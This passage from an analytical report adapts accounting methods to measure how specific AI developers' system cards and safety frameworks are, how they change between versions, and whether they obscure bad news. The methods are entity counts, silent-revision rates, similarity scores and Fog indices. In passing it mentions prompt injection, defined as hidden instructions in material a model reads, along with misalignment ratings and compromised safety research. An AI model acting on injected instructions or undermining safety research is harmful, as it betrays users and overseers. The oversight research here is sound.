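The same problem arises in much more detailed documents. In the Claude 4 card's passage on nuclear and radiological risk, Anthropic explains that it does not run those tests itself. The US National Nuclear Security Administration helps evaluate the models, and Anthropic does not publish the results, with good reason, since the agency is protecting sensitive information. But a search for "nuclear" would still count the card as covering the subject. The card also reports that outside experts analyse Anthropic's carbon footprint each year,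 but gives no figure. Willison's response was "Show us the numbers!" The transparency index gave Anthropic no points on energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

Keyword searches are more reliable for showing that a topic is missing than for showing how specifically it is covered. If a search with all the likely synonyms finds no mention of a topic, the developer probably did not report on it, unless the material is in a companion document or an image. If the search does find a match, someone still has to read the passage. Developers could also raise a published keyword score by adding words to a card without testing anything.

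### Counting names, numbers and dates

Accounting researchers have a measure of specificity that requires no list of topics. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu studied the part of an annual report where a company describes the risks it faces. They used software that recognises named entities, meaning expressions that pick out a particular thing. It looked for seven types: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. The measure is a simple rate:

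specificity = named entities ÷ total words

Investors reacted more strongly to company reports with more specific risk sections, and financial analysts were better able to judge those companies' risks. This suggests the measure captures something readers of these reports can use.

System cards need a different set of entities. The invented sentence from the start of this report, "The model refused 188 of 200 requests for working exploit code in our May test", contains only one entity of the seven types, the date. The software would skip 188 and 200 because they are plain counts. Replacing them with "94%" would raise the score, although the reader would no longer know the sample size. Some programs recognise plain numbers, but they would also pick up section numbers, model versions and stray page numbers left by PDF conversion.

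The measure can also rank two passages in the wrong order. Wan and colleagues quote two OpenAI descriptions of how it enforces its usage rules. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI explained that reviewers and automated classifiers looked for violations, that it could warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking the rules, and that it investigated unusual traffic. In the passage quoted from the o3 card, OpenAI says only that the model can refuse to use its image tool if a prompt may violate OpenAI's policies. The table gives a hand count of the seven types for these two passages and for Anthropic's sentence on training data.

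| Passage | Words | Entities | Per 100 words | Without the developer's own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 card, on enforcement | 123 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 card, on enforcement | 20 | 1 ("OpenAI") | 5.0 | 0 |
| Claude 4 card, on training data | 62 | 2 ("March 2025", "Anthropic") | 3.2 | 1.6 |

By this measure the o3 sentence is the most specific of the three, because it includes the company's name. Removing developers' own names gives both OpenAI passages a score of zero, which is still wrong, because a reader learns far more from the GPT-4 passage. That passage describes a procedure, and people describe procedures with ordinary words such as "suspend" and "reviewers". The software might do worse than the hand count on the Claude 4 sentence, because it could mistake "Claude" for a person and count three more entities.

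Entity counts are more useful for passages that report test results, where a name or number usually carries information, but an analyst should still leave out the tables. If a developer adds ten rows of coding benchmarks, its card scores as more specific because it contains more names and numbers, though readers learn nothing more about danger. The safest use is to compare the same section of successive cards from one developer, after removing the names of the developer and its products. An analyst could also count only the test results that come with a sample size. That would be closer to what readers need, but a person would have to do much of the counting.

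### Comparing one generation with the next

A card can be specific about every test and still make it hard to see what changed since the previous model. Campsie and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, found this in September 2026 when they tried to fit the most useful facts about each frontier model onto a trading card. They collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards, along with release pages and evaluation reports. System cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. The overall average must exclude some of the 22 cards, since 22 cards of that length would total about 675,000 words.

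Campsie and colleagues found that some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful, and that developers often test different things. Two cards full of numbers may therefore have few results in common. Even when both include the same benchmark, the developers may have used different versions, tools or settings.

Changes of benchmark also interrupt comparisons between generations. As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, it stops distinguishing between them, and developers replace it with a harder one. This is a good reason to retire a test, so a missing benchmark is weak evidence that a developer is hiding a decline. But readers lose the comparison unless the developer also runs the old model on the new test. The two virology scores for o3 show how much this can matter, because o1's result on the harder version revealed the improvement.

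Free Systems' *Model Cards* website has 28 trading cards for models from nine developers and invites readers to look for gaps in reporting and changes between generations. Its nine OpenAI models run from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, one of the longest series available for a single developer. There are fewer system cards than trading cards because Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have separate trading cards but share a system card. Each trading card has room for only a few results and a short description, so an analyst should use the site to find the system cards and score those instead.

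For a developer with several generations of cards, the record for each test should include the test's name, version and settings, and whether the developer reported the previous model's score under the same conditions. An analyst could add that last item to the STREAM criteria. Checking this item requires no judgment about wording, and it helps distinguish a developer that has switched to a harder test from one that has made its models impossible to compare.

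## Measuring what changes from one version to the next

Anthropic's system cards more than doubled in length between May 2025 and June 2026, but the sentence describing the training data shrank from 62 words to 29. In June 2026 Anthropic mentioned only "a proprietary mix" of public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The passage no longer includes the cutoff date or the users who had opted in, both of which were in the Claude 4 sentence.

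Totals don't show a change like this, because the card got longer, neither sentence contains a hedge, and a search for "training data" finds a match in both cards. To find it, an analyst has to list what the earlier document contains and look for each item in the later one. The same comparison also reveals dropped tests, removed numbers and softened commitments. The analyst still has to check each apparent loss against the developer's other documents and, here, against the cards that Anthropic published in between.

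### How Zhu traced 710 commitments

The fullest comparison of this kind covers safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version from the twelve developers that had published a framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Seven of them (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI) had revised theirs, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of those pairs in full. Five of the remaining seven pairs came with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, so Zhu counted them as having no silent changes.

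The unit of comparison was a commitment, meaning any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". The twelve pairs contained 710 of them. Each one went through the same steps:

1. **Find the counterpart.** The coder looks for the commitment in the later version and records it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to a less binding place, such as a companion document. Commitments that appear only in the later version count as added.
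2. **Decide whether the change is material.** It is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result.
3. **Check the developer's own account.** The coder reads the changelog or announcement and asks whether someone who read nothing else would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment or its general subject but not the direction, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent.

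Zhu also treats dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" as material, because the list defines what the commitment covers, whereas a list that begins with "for example" only illustrates the commitment. Zhu counts a commitment that becomes stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakened.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form, depending on how it treats partly announced changes:

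strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes

OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in December 2023 and version 2, with a twelve-item changelog, in April 2025. Zhu found 42 material changes between the two, of which 18 were announced, 14 partly announced and 10 unannounced.

strict rate = (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 24 ÷ 42 = 0.57

lenient rate = 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24

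OpenAI announced in item 11 of its changelog that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Other changes are missing from the changelog. For example, OpenAI committed in the beta version to "continue to enable external research and government access", but version 2 keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

### What developers left out of their accounts

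Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with some account from the developer.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
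| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** | **64%** | **30%** |

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them. They contain 88 material changes, but a rate of silence can't be calculated for xAI without an account to compare them against. A developer that explains none of its changes therefore drops out of the average, just as a developer without a system card drops out of an average page count.

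Longer accounts were not clearly better. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words but failed to fully identify 58 of the 86 changes. Google DeepMind used 358 words for version 3.1 and failed to do so for 13 of 27. The strict rate tended to be lower when developers listed more separate items, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

Zhu found that Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 showed all five material changes, whereas the company's two written summaries of that revision did not identify two of them. But a redline marks a corrected typo the same way as a lowered threshold. Zhu therefore wants developers to list each material change and its direction, which goes further than the justification that some laws already require.

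Excluding additions, 230 of the 306 material changes across all twelve revisions (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share falls to 70% if commitments that moved in both directions are also excluded. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

That difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, where the figures are 33% and 30%. Developers were about as likely to leave out a weakening altogether as a strengthening. With weakened commitments, though, they more often mentioned the subject without making clear that the commitment had become weaker. Readers then know where to look, but they have to compare the two texts to see how the commitment changed.

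### A threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind's framework includes a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0 (February 2025), a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to produce AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 (September 2025), the model must have "been used" in this way, and the progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

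The new wording has no more hedges than the old, so a hedge count would not detect the change. But version 3.0 drops the multiple and the baseline period, which readers of version 2.0 could have used to check whether the pace of progress had roughly doubled from 2020–2024. It also drops the word "can", so a model now seems to reach the threshold only after someone has used it to speed up research. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. Zhu coded the change as a partly announced weakening.

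The change would be material even without the 2x figure, because the years were part of the threshold itself. Losing the 2x figure alone might not be material, since "e.g." arguably made it only an example, and Zhu's rules normally treat a lost example as immaterial.

The same revision also contains changes that a hedge count would catch. Google DeepMind had written that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, "will be updated through red-teaming". In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The announcement of this revision did not fully identify any of its 17 weakenings.

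### How far to trust the rates

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and a sample of the rest. Zhu was the only human coder, and all the others were Claude models. Zhu also wrote the rules, proposed the hypothesis and resolved the disputed cases. Human coders would be especially useful for the 165 of the 392 changes that come from Anthropic's own framework, because Anthropic makes Claude.

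Zhu had two other Claude models code 50 commitments from scratch. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement with Zhu was weaker on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. It was 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale that corrects for chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced.

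These problems affected the strict rate fairly little. On the sample, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The finding that accounts fail to fully identify most changes is therefore better supported than any figure for how many changes they omit altogether.

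Counting whole sections instead of single commitments, and treating a section as announced if the developer identified any change in it, lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Zhu had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 64% is high. Companies in other industries may describe changes to their safety policies no better. Zhu also makes no claim about motive. The people who write a changelog may know the new measures best, or they may think in themes and overlook the individual commitments under each. Thinking in themes doesn't explain why weakenings are less visible than strengthenings, but that can happen without a company intending to hide anything.

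### Applying the method to system cards

Zhu excluded system cards because each one reports on a model at a single moment. The cards contain mostly test results, so the natural unit to compare is a test rather than a commitment. The analyst lists every test in the earlier card, with its version, settings and sample size, and finds the matching test in the next card.

| Code | Meaning | What the developer should state |
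|---|---|---|
| Kept | Same test under the same conditions | The previous model's score |
| Changed | Same test with a different version, setting or threshold | Both versions, and the effect on the score |
| Replaced | A different test of the same ability | Why the old test went, and the old model's score on the new one |
| Dropped | No counterpart in the card or its companion documents | The reason |

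The analyst then records whether the developer stated the change, partly stated it or left it out, and calculates the strict and lenient rates from the changed, replaced and dropped tests. These rates exclude additions, which Zhu counted, because readers can see a new test in the card itself. Excluding additions would have made little difference to Zhu's results, since the strict rate for the remaining 241 changes is 66%.

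The first difficulty is deciding what counts as the developer's account of what changed. The changelog at the front of an Anthropic card lists edits to that card, not its differences from the previous model's card. On the Claude Opus 4.8 card of May 2026, for example, Anthropic listed a single correction, to the token limit of one test. So the analyst has to treat the text of the new card as the account, preferably with separate results for the whole card and its summary.

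A card may also have more than one predecessor. In June 2026 Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with both Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, and the more capable Mythos Preview from April. It rated the new model's alignment as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8's and "slightly behind" Mythos Preview's. An analyst could reasonably conclude that alignment had stayed about the same or got slightly worse, depending on which predecessor they chose.

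The same choice arises with commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic edited the Opus 4.6 card so that a commitment about "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" covered only "frontier models". This made the commitment narrower than in the first version of the card. But Anthropic explained that the edit restored the wording of the Opus 4.5 card, so the commitment did not change from one model's card to the next.

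In the same month, Anthropic replaced every mention of "OSWorld", a test of how well a model operates a computer, with "OSWorld-Verified". Software that matched tests by name would record one test as dropped and another as added, though only the label in the card had changed.

Some changes between Anthropic's cards are easy to code because Anthropic states them in full. In September 2026 it raised the misalignment rating and gave the old rating, the new one and the reason in its summary. It apparently also explained why it dropped MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images on which Opus 4.6 had scored 70.6%. Anthropic left the benchmark out of the April card for Mythos Preview because it could not resolve concerns that the questions had leaked into the training data, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of that part of the card.

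The threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons is harder to classify. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, it had covered models that could significantly help attackers, and Anthropic narrowed it to models that could stand in for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz considered this a weakening, since fewer models would reach the new threshold. He noted that Anthropic called the change a revision in its safety framework but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card. Under Zhu's rules, the change would probably count as partly announced, because a reader of the card learns that the wording is different but not that the threshold is higher.

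Anthropic dated the revised framework May 26. Two weeks later, on June 9, it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the description Anthropic had just dropped. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of the old threshold, which may have had other conditions, but a reader who compared only the verdicts in two cards would not know that the threshold had changed.

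### The Fable 5 card as a test case

Simula reported that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, the leak of test data into training. If Simula is right, a reader could notice the omission only by comparing the June card with earlier versions.

The April card for Mythos Preview had a section on contamination that covered three benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same online summary, explains that Anthropic had Claude compare each of the model's fixes with the official solution and score how likely the fix was to be memorised. When Anthropic left out the suspicious fixes, the model kept its lead at every threshold for suspicion.

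The June card's contents list has no section on contamination, but it does include an appendix with a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, so the card still covers some of the subject. The passages on individual benchmarks may cover the rest. To find out, a coder would search the June card for "contamination", "memorization" and similar words, then look for each of the April card's checks. Simula does not specify in its published summary which details went missing, so its finding is a useful starting point for this coding but cannot replace it.

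Simula also found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google. Counting dropped items penalises developers that used to disclose the most, because a developer that never discussed contamination has nothing to drop. An analyst should therefore report both the number of items each developer dropped and the number in its latest card.

Simula's complaints about safety results show why the choice of predecessor matters. Simula reported that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. In its summary, Anthropic described the model's resistance to such attacks as "broadly comparable" to that of its two predecessors, with scores between theirs on some tests and the best result so far on an outside benchmark. Both accounts could be true, because a score between those of two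 predecessors is worse than one and better than the other.

The sevenfold increase in compromised safety research would count as stated if we measure the whole card, but as omitted if we measure only the summary. Simula's objection to the reassuring headline is essentially that the card reports the increase and the summary leaves it out.

Anthropic's replacement of its hidden safeguard on frontier AI development differs because the change happened within one card. The June 11 changelog lists the edits in detail, down to the deletion of the word "further" from one section, so the change would count as announced under Zhu's rules. But the changelog does not reproduce the old description, so readers can check it only against a saved copy or excerpts such as the one Willison had quoted the day before.

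Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Simula's analysis. It could settle the contamination question quickly by pointing to the pages where the missing details now appear or by explaining why it removed them.

### Change scores from accounting

Coding by hand is slow, and accounting researchers have used a faster method on thousands of company reports. They compare the words in two successive reports and calculate a single score for how much the text changed.

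Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, applied this to the section of an annual report where managers explain the year's results. They reasoned that this section is probably uninformative if it barely changes after a year in which the company's fortunes changed a great deal. Their paper introduced cosine similarity to accounting research, according to Tucker's own publication list. The method counts how often each word appears in the two texts, which here are called a and b:

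similarity = sum of (count in a × count in b) ÷ (√(sum of squared counts in a) × √(sum of squared counts in b))

Identical texts score 1 and texts with no words in common score 0. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives the amount of change. For example, the earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold sentence has 20 words and the later one has 16. Multiplying the two counts for each shared word and adding the products gives 17. The squared word counts add up to 22 for the earlier version and 18 for the later one.

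similarity = 17 ÷ (√22 × √18) = 17 ÷ 19.9 = 0.85

The change score is therefore 0.15, although the threshold has lost both of its numbers. Replacing "accelerating" with "speeding up" would also give a score above zero, without changing the meaning. In a whole framework of several thousand words, either edit would barely affect the score.

Brown and Tucker studied American reports from 1997 to 2006. Companies that had gone through larger economic changes rewrote the section more, which suggests that the score reflects real changes. Share prices also moved more when the section had changed more, but financial analysts' forecasts did not. Over the decade the sections became longer while the change scores fell, and the price reaction to them weakened. Companies were apparently adding text that they carried over from one year to the next.

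Companies usually repeat most of their previous report, so a company that changes the text may be revealing something. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested this idea on all the quarterly and annual reports that American companies filed between 1995 and 2014. For each month, the researchers ranked companies by how similar their latest report was to an earlier one, using four different measures of similarity, and divided them into fifths. They calculated the return from buying shares in the fifth whose reports had changed least and betting against the fifth whose reports had changed most.

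In the best case, this strategy earned 1.88% a month more than the usual risk factors would predict, or over 22% a year. *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?*, LeCompte's summary of the 2018 version, gives a range of 0.18% to 0.55% a month across the four measures. Changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies. The most informative changes concerned the chief executive and finance chief, lawsuits, and the risk section.

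Share prices did not react when the reports came out, but moved later, when the news behind the changes emerged in other ways. Cohen and colleagues concluded that investors had not noticed the changes. One possible reason is that annual reports were more than six times as long by 2014 as in 1995, according to the NBER digest *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* Brown and Tucker did find a price reaction, but they looked at one section of the report in an earlier period, and the reaction was already fading.

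These results depend on companies reusing text by default, which they do only in parts of a system card. Tests change with each generation of models, so a similarity score for a whole card would mostly measure turnover in benchmarks. The method suits passages that recur from card to card, such as the description of training data, the definitions of thresholds and the conclusions about catastrophic risk. Analysts can use low similarity to choose which of these passages to compare by hand. Very high similarity can also be a warning sign if the model has changed a great deal and the description has not. In June 2026 Anthropic still described its data processing with the phrase "including deduplication and classification", which it had used for Claude 4 thirteen months earlier.

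Cohen and colleagues could also check whether changes in wording meant anything by comparing them with later share prices and bankruptcies. For system cards, the nearest equivalents are later corrections, incidents and changes in a developer's own risk ratings. There are far fewer of these, so an analyst could examine individual cases but could not yet run the same statistical tests.

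## Testing for obfuscation with methods from accounting

Comparing two versions of a card can show what a developer removed, but not whether the developer meant to hide it. Accounting researchers study this question by testing whether companies' reports are harder to read when results are poor, as they should be if managers write obscurely to hide bad news. A study of more than 55,000 annual reports found this pattern, but an effect that small would not be detectable in a few dozen system cards. Comparing passages within a single card is more likely to work, provided the analyst can identify bad news without relying on the developer's description of it.

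### Annual reports in good years and bad

The obfuscation hypothesis holds that managers make reports harder to read when results are bad. It draws on the accounting researcher Robert Bloomfield's 2002 argument that when information takes effort to extract, fewer investors act on it, so share prices reflect it late or only in part. Managers who have to publish bad news can therefore soften its effect by making it harder to extract. *Reluctant Disclosure and Transparency* extends the argument to environmental disclosures, where companies want to look good but face pressure to publish facts that count against them. AI developers are in a similar position when they report their own safety tests.

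The first large test came from Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, which a journal published in 2008. Most earlier studies had covered 50 reports or fewer. Li collected 55,719 reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2004, removed the tables, and measured each report's length and its Fog index, a readability formula:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + 100 × share of words with three or more syllables)

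The score estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand the text on a first reading. If sentences average 25 words and 20% of the words are long, the score is 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18. On the usual scale, 12 to 14 is ideal, 14 to 18 is difficult, and 18 or more is unreadable. The average annual report scored 19.4, compared with 15.2 for editorials in the *Wall Street Journal*.

Companies that made a loss filed reports that were about 20% longer and scored 0.16 points higher on Fog, after controlling for reasons other than obfuscation, including company size, age, industry, mergers and earnings volatility. The gap in Fog is small compared with the spread across all reports, the middle half of which scored between 18.4 and 20.2. Earnings explained almost none of that variation.

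Li found a more substantial link among profitable companies, whose profits were less likely to last when their reports were harder to read. This suggests that dense writing may help managers present profits that came from luck as good performance. Li found no matching pattern among companies with losses.

Li acknowledged that bad news may simply be harder to present, which could explain these results without any intent to obfuscate. Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, weighed this and other explanations, and looked at one company's reports over three years. A company with a loss often has a lawsuit, a closure or a change of strategy to explain, and explaining any of these honestly takes more words than describing a steady year.

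Li tried to separate the two explanations by looking at incentives. Executives with many unexercised stock options gain more from delaying bad news, and the link between dense reports and short-lived profits was stronger at their companies. Options should not affect how hard a business is to explain, so this is better evidence of motive than the readability scores alone. But Li found that dense reports did not predict share returns over the next four years. Apparently the reports did not mislead investors, and Li called it a puzzle how managers benefited.

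### Why the Fog index misfires on system cards

The Fog index counts every word of three or more syllables as hard. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, checked which long words raise the Fog scores of annual reports. Most were ordinary business words such as "company", "operations" and "management", which readers of these reports understand.

System cards have the same problem with "evaluation" and "capability", which have five syllables each. The invented sentence "We ran the evaluation twice, and the model's capability did not change" has 12 words, two of them long (16.7%), so it scores 0.4 × (12 + 16.7) = 11.5. Changing "evaluation" to "test" and "capability" to "skill" lowers the score to 4.8. The two words add almost seven years of schooling to the score, though anyone who opens a system card knows both.

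Model names also distort the score. "Gemini" has three syllables and "Claude" has one, so under Li's definition, naming the model worsens the scores of Google's cards relative to Anthropic's.

Sentence length is a more sensible sign of difficulty, but Loughran and McDonald found it hard to measure accurately in financial documents. Two sentences from Anthropic's summaries show why. Both report that the model is well below Anthropic's human staff at AI research and that progress is following its trend. The June 2026 version has 27 words and a Fog score of about 21. The September version has 43 words and a score of about 26, so it seems to require five more years of schooling to read. But the September sentence contains a colon, and software that ends sentences at colons would count it as two sentences and lower the score to about 17.

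Loughran and McDonald recommended replacing Fog with the size of the complete file that a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. After larger filings, share prices were more volatile, earnings surprises were bigger and analysts disagreed more. Company complexity did not seem to explain this. Loughran and McDonald did not expect file size to work well on other kinds of document, such as press releases. For system cards, the nearest equivalent is the number of characters in the extracted text. In a later review, *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), they proposed measuring a document's complexity instead of its readability.

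Siano and Wysocki, in *Primacy of Numbers*, found that readability scores depend heavily on how many numbers a text contains. Once they accounted for this, most of the earlier links between readability and economic outcomes largely disappeared. System cards report results in numbers, so a passage on a failed test could score differently from one on general policy simply because it contains more numbers. Analysts should compare passages with a similar density of numbers.

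### Separating hard subjects from hard writing

A text can be complex because its subject is complex or because its writer wants to confuse the reader. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review of this literature, notes that researchers struggle to separate difficult language from other sources of complexity. The best-known attempt is *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018), which uses earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which managers present results and then answer questions from financial analysts.

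Calls suit the purpose better than written reports. As *Financial statement comparability and managers' linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) explains, written filings contain a lot of boilerplate that hardly changes from year to year, whereas managers choose their words more freely on a call. Calls also include a second group of speakers, and the method depends on them:

1. **Score both sides.** The researchers calculate the complexity of the managers' language and, separately, of the analysts' questions.
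2. **Use the analysts as a yardstick.** Analysts want to understand the company and have no reason to obscure anything. If their questions are complex, the business probably is too.
3. **Predict the managers' score.** Across many calls, the researchers estimate how complex managers' language usually is when analysts speak at a given level.
4. **Split the score.** The predicted part is the informative component. Whatever is left over is the obfuscation component.

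managers' complexity = a + b × analysts' complexity + remainder

As an invented example, suppose managers score 15 on a call where the analysts' questions predict 13. The informative component is 13 and the obfuscation component is 2. If they also score 15 on a call where the questions predict 16, the obfuscation component is −1, meaning that they spoke more plainly than the subject seemed to require.

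Bushee and colleagues then tested how the two components relate to information asymmetry, the advantage that better-informed traders have over everyone else. The informative component was associated with less asymmetry and the obfuscation component with more. A single complexity score combines the two, so their effects can partly cancel out. Arnold's (2018) digest with the same title, *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, linked the obfuscation component to a decline of up to 12% in liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade the shares.

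Technical language can also help expert readers. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) studied earnings calls and found that precise language is useful when experts exchange information. A system card full of machine learning terms may therefore be the one that another laboratory finds clearest and a legislator finds least clear.

System cards don't include questions from analysts. The closest substitute is text by outside evaluators about the same model and the same risk. A researcher could, for example, compare the developer's passage on cyberattacks with the UK AI Security Institute's report on them, and record how much longer, denser or less specific the developer's version is. There are too few such pairs to estimate a reliable prediction formula, so for now researchers would have to use the plain difference. Developers can also influence the text used for comparison. Anthropic was able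 to review and edit METR's summary in its November 2026 card, whereas managers can't edit analysts' questions.

### Five signatures to look for

If developers obscure bad news, their system cards should show certain patterns. The table lists five, each with the accounting measure it is based on and the innocent explanation an analyst would have to rule out.

| Signature | Measure in accounting | Equivalent in system cards | Data needed | Main rival explanation |
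|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual length or complexity when results worsen | Length and Fog beyond what a company's size, age and business predict | Words per test beyond what its type and novelty predict | Word count for each test, and whether the test is new | Bad results take more explaining |
| More boilerplate | Share of text made up of phrases common to many reports | Share of a passage that repeats an earlier card or matches other developers' cards | The same section from every earlier card | Nothing relevant has changed |
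| Fewer specifics | Names, numbers and dates per word | Share of results with a sample size, a baseline and a threshold | Codes for each test, such as the STREAM criteria | The details are dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| More hedging around unfavourable findings | Uncertainty words per 1,000 words | Hedged share of unfavourable claims minus that of favourable ones | Claims coded for direction and for hedges | The evidence for the bad result is weaker |
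| Bad results in denser passages | Separate scores for each section of the report | Whether each result is in the summary, the body, a table or an appendix | The location of every result | A summary has room for only a few results |

Li's figures show why an analyst should compare passages within a card instead of whole cards. Suppose that system cards vary in Fog as much as annual reports do, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and that bad news adds the same 0.16 points. An analyst would then need about 1,200 cards with bad news and 1,200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A long card contains hundreds of results, and comparing passages about good and bad results within it avoids differences between developers, years and layouts.

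The location test is the easiest to run, because it needs a list of results and a record of which ones appear in the summary. Suppose a card has 60 favourable changes and 20 unfavourable ones, and its summary includes 15 of the favourable changes (25%) and two of the unfavourable ones (10%). If the developer had picked 17 results at random, two or fewer would have been unfavourable about 13% of the time, so one card is not enough and the analyst should pool several from the same developer. Results also differ in importance. The sevenfold rise in compromised safety research that Anthropic left out of its June summary matters more than a small decline on a minor test, so the analyst should have someone rate each result's importance without seeing where it appeared.

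Li's results suggest looking at each section separately. The link between low earnings and Fog was strongest in the section where managers discuss the year in their own words, while the link between low earnings and length was stronger in the notes to the accounts. Similarly, a system card could be vague in its summary and overlong in its technical sections.

The boilerplate test works only with outside evidence that something has changed. Anthropic's June and September sentences on automated AI research illustrate this. Both compare the model with Anthropic's own staff, and both are followed by METR's agreement. In June Anthropic described the model's capabilities as "on the expected trendline of improvement", and in September it described the model's effect on research as "in line with current trends". Neither sentence gives the rate of the trend. If progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic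 could still accurately describe a new model as in line with current trends, and a reader would learn nothing about the change. Repeating the sentence would be reasonable if the pace had stayed the same.

Hedging can be a misleading sign of obfuscation. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which gave outsiders a rare chance to compare it with the published one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"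 would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence has fewer hedges than the private text and is easier to read, so a hedging test and a Fog test would not flag it. Only a specificity test would, because the sentence leaves out the estimate and the doubt about whether the real figure was above or below two. If developers obscure bad news this way, the analyst should look for missing uncertainty as well as extra uncertainty.

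### What counts as bad news for an AI model

Li could use earnings because every company reports them, auditors check them, and a loss is worse than a profit for everyone concerned. AI models have no equivalent measure, and it is not clear which results are bad. Anthropic told customers in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Customers will see that as good news, but someone assessing whether AI can automate research will see a higher risk. The analyst therefore has to code each result by what it implies for safety, and expect developers to be more open about an alarming ability when it also helps sell the model.

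Four kinds of evidence could stand in for earnings. The most plentiful is a regression, a safety result that is worse than the previous model's. One card can contain dozens, enough to compare passages. But the developer chooses the tests, the predecessor and the results to publish. A developer that left out its bad results would appear to have none, so regressions can show only whether it obscured the ones it reported.

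Crossing a risk threshold is more serious, since the developer has promised to respond with stronger safeguards. But the developer both writes the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's August report had sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expected developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically had not. If he is right, an analyst can use thresholds to tell when a developer is worried, but not as a fixed standard of bad news.

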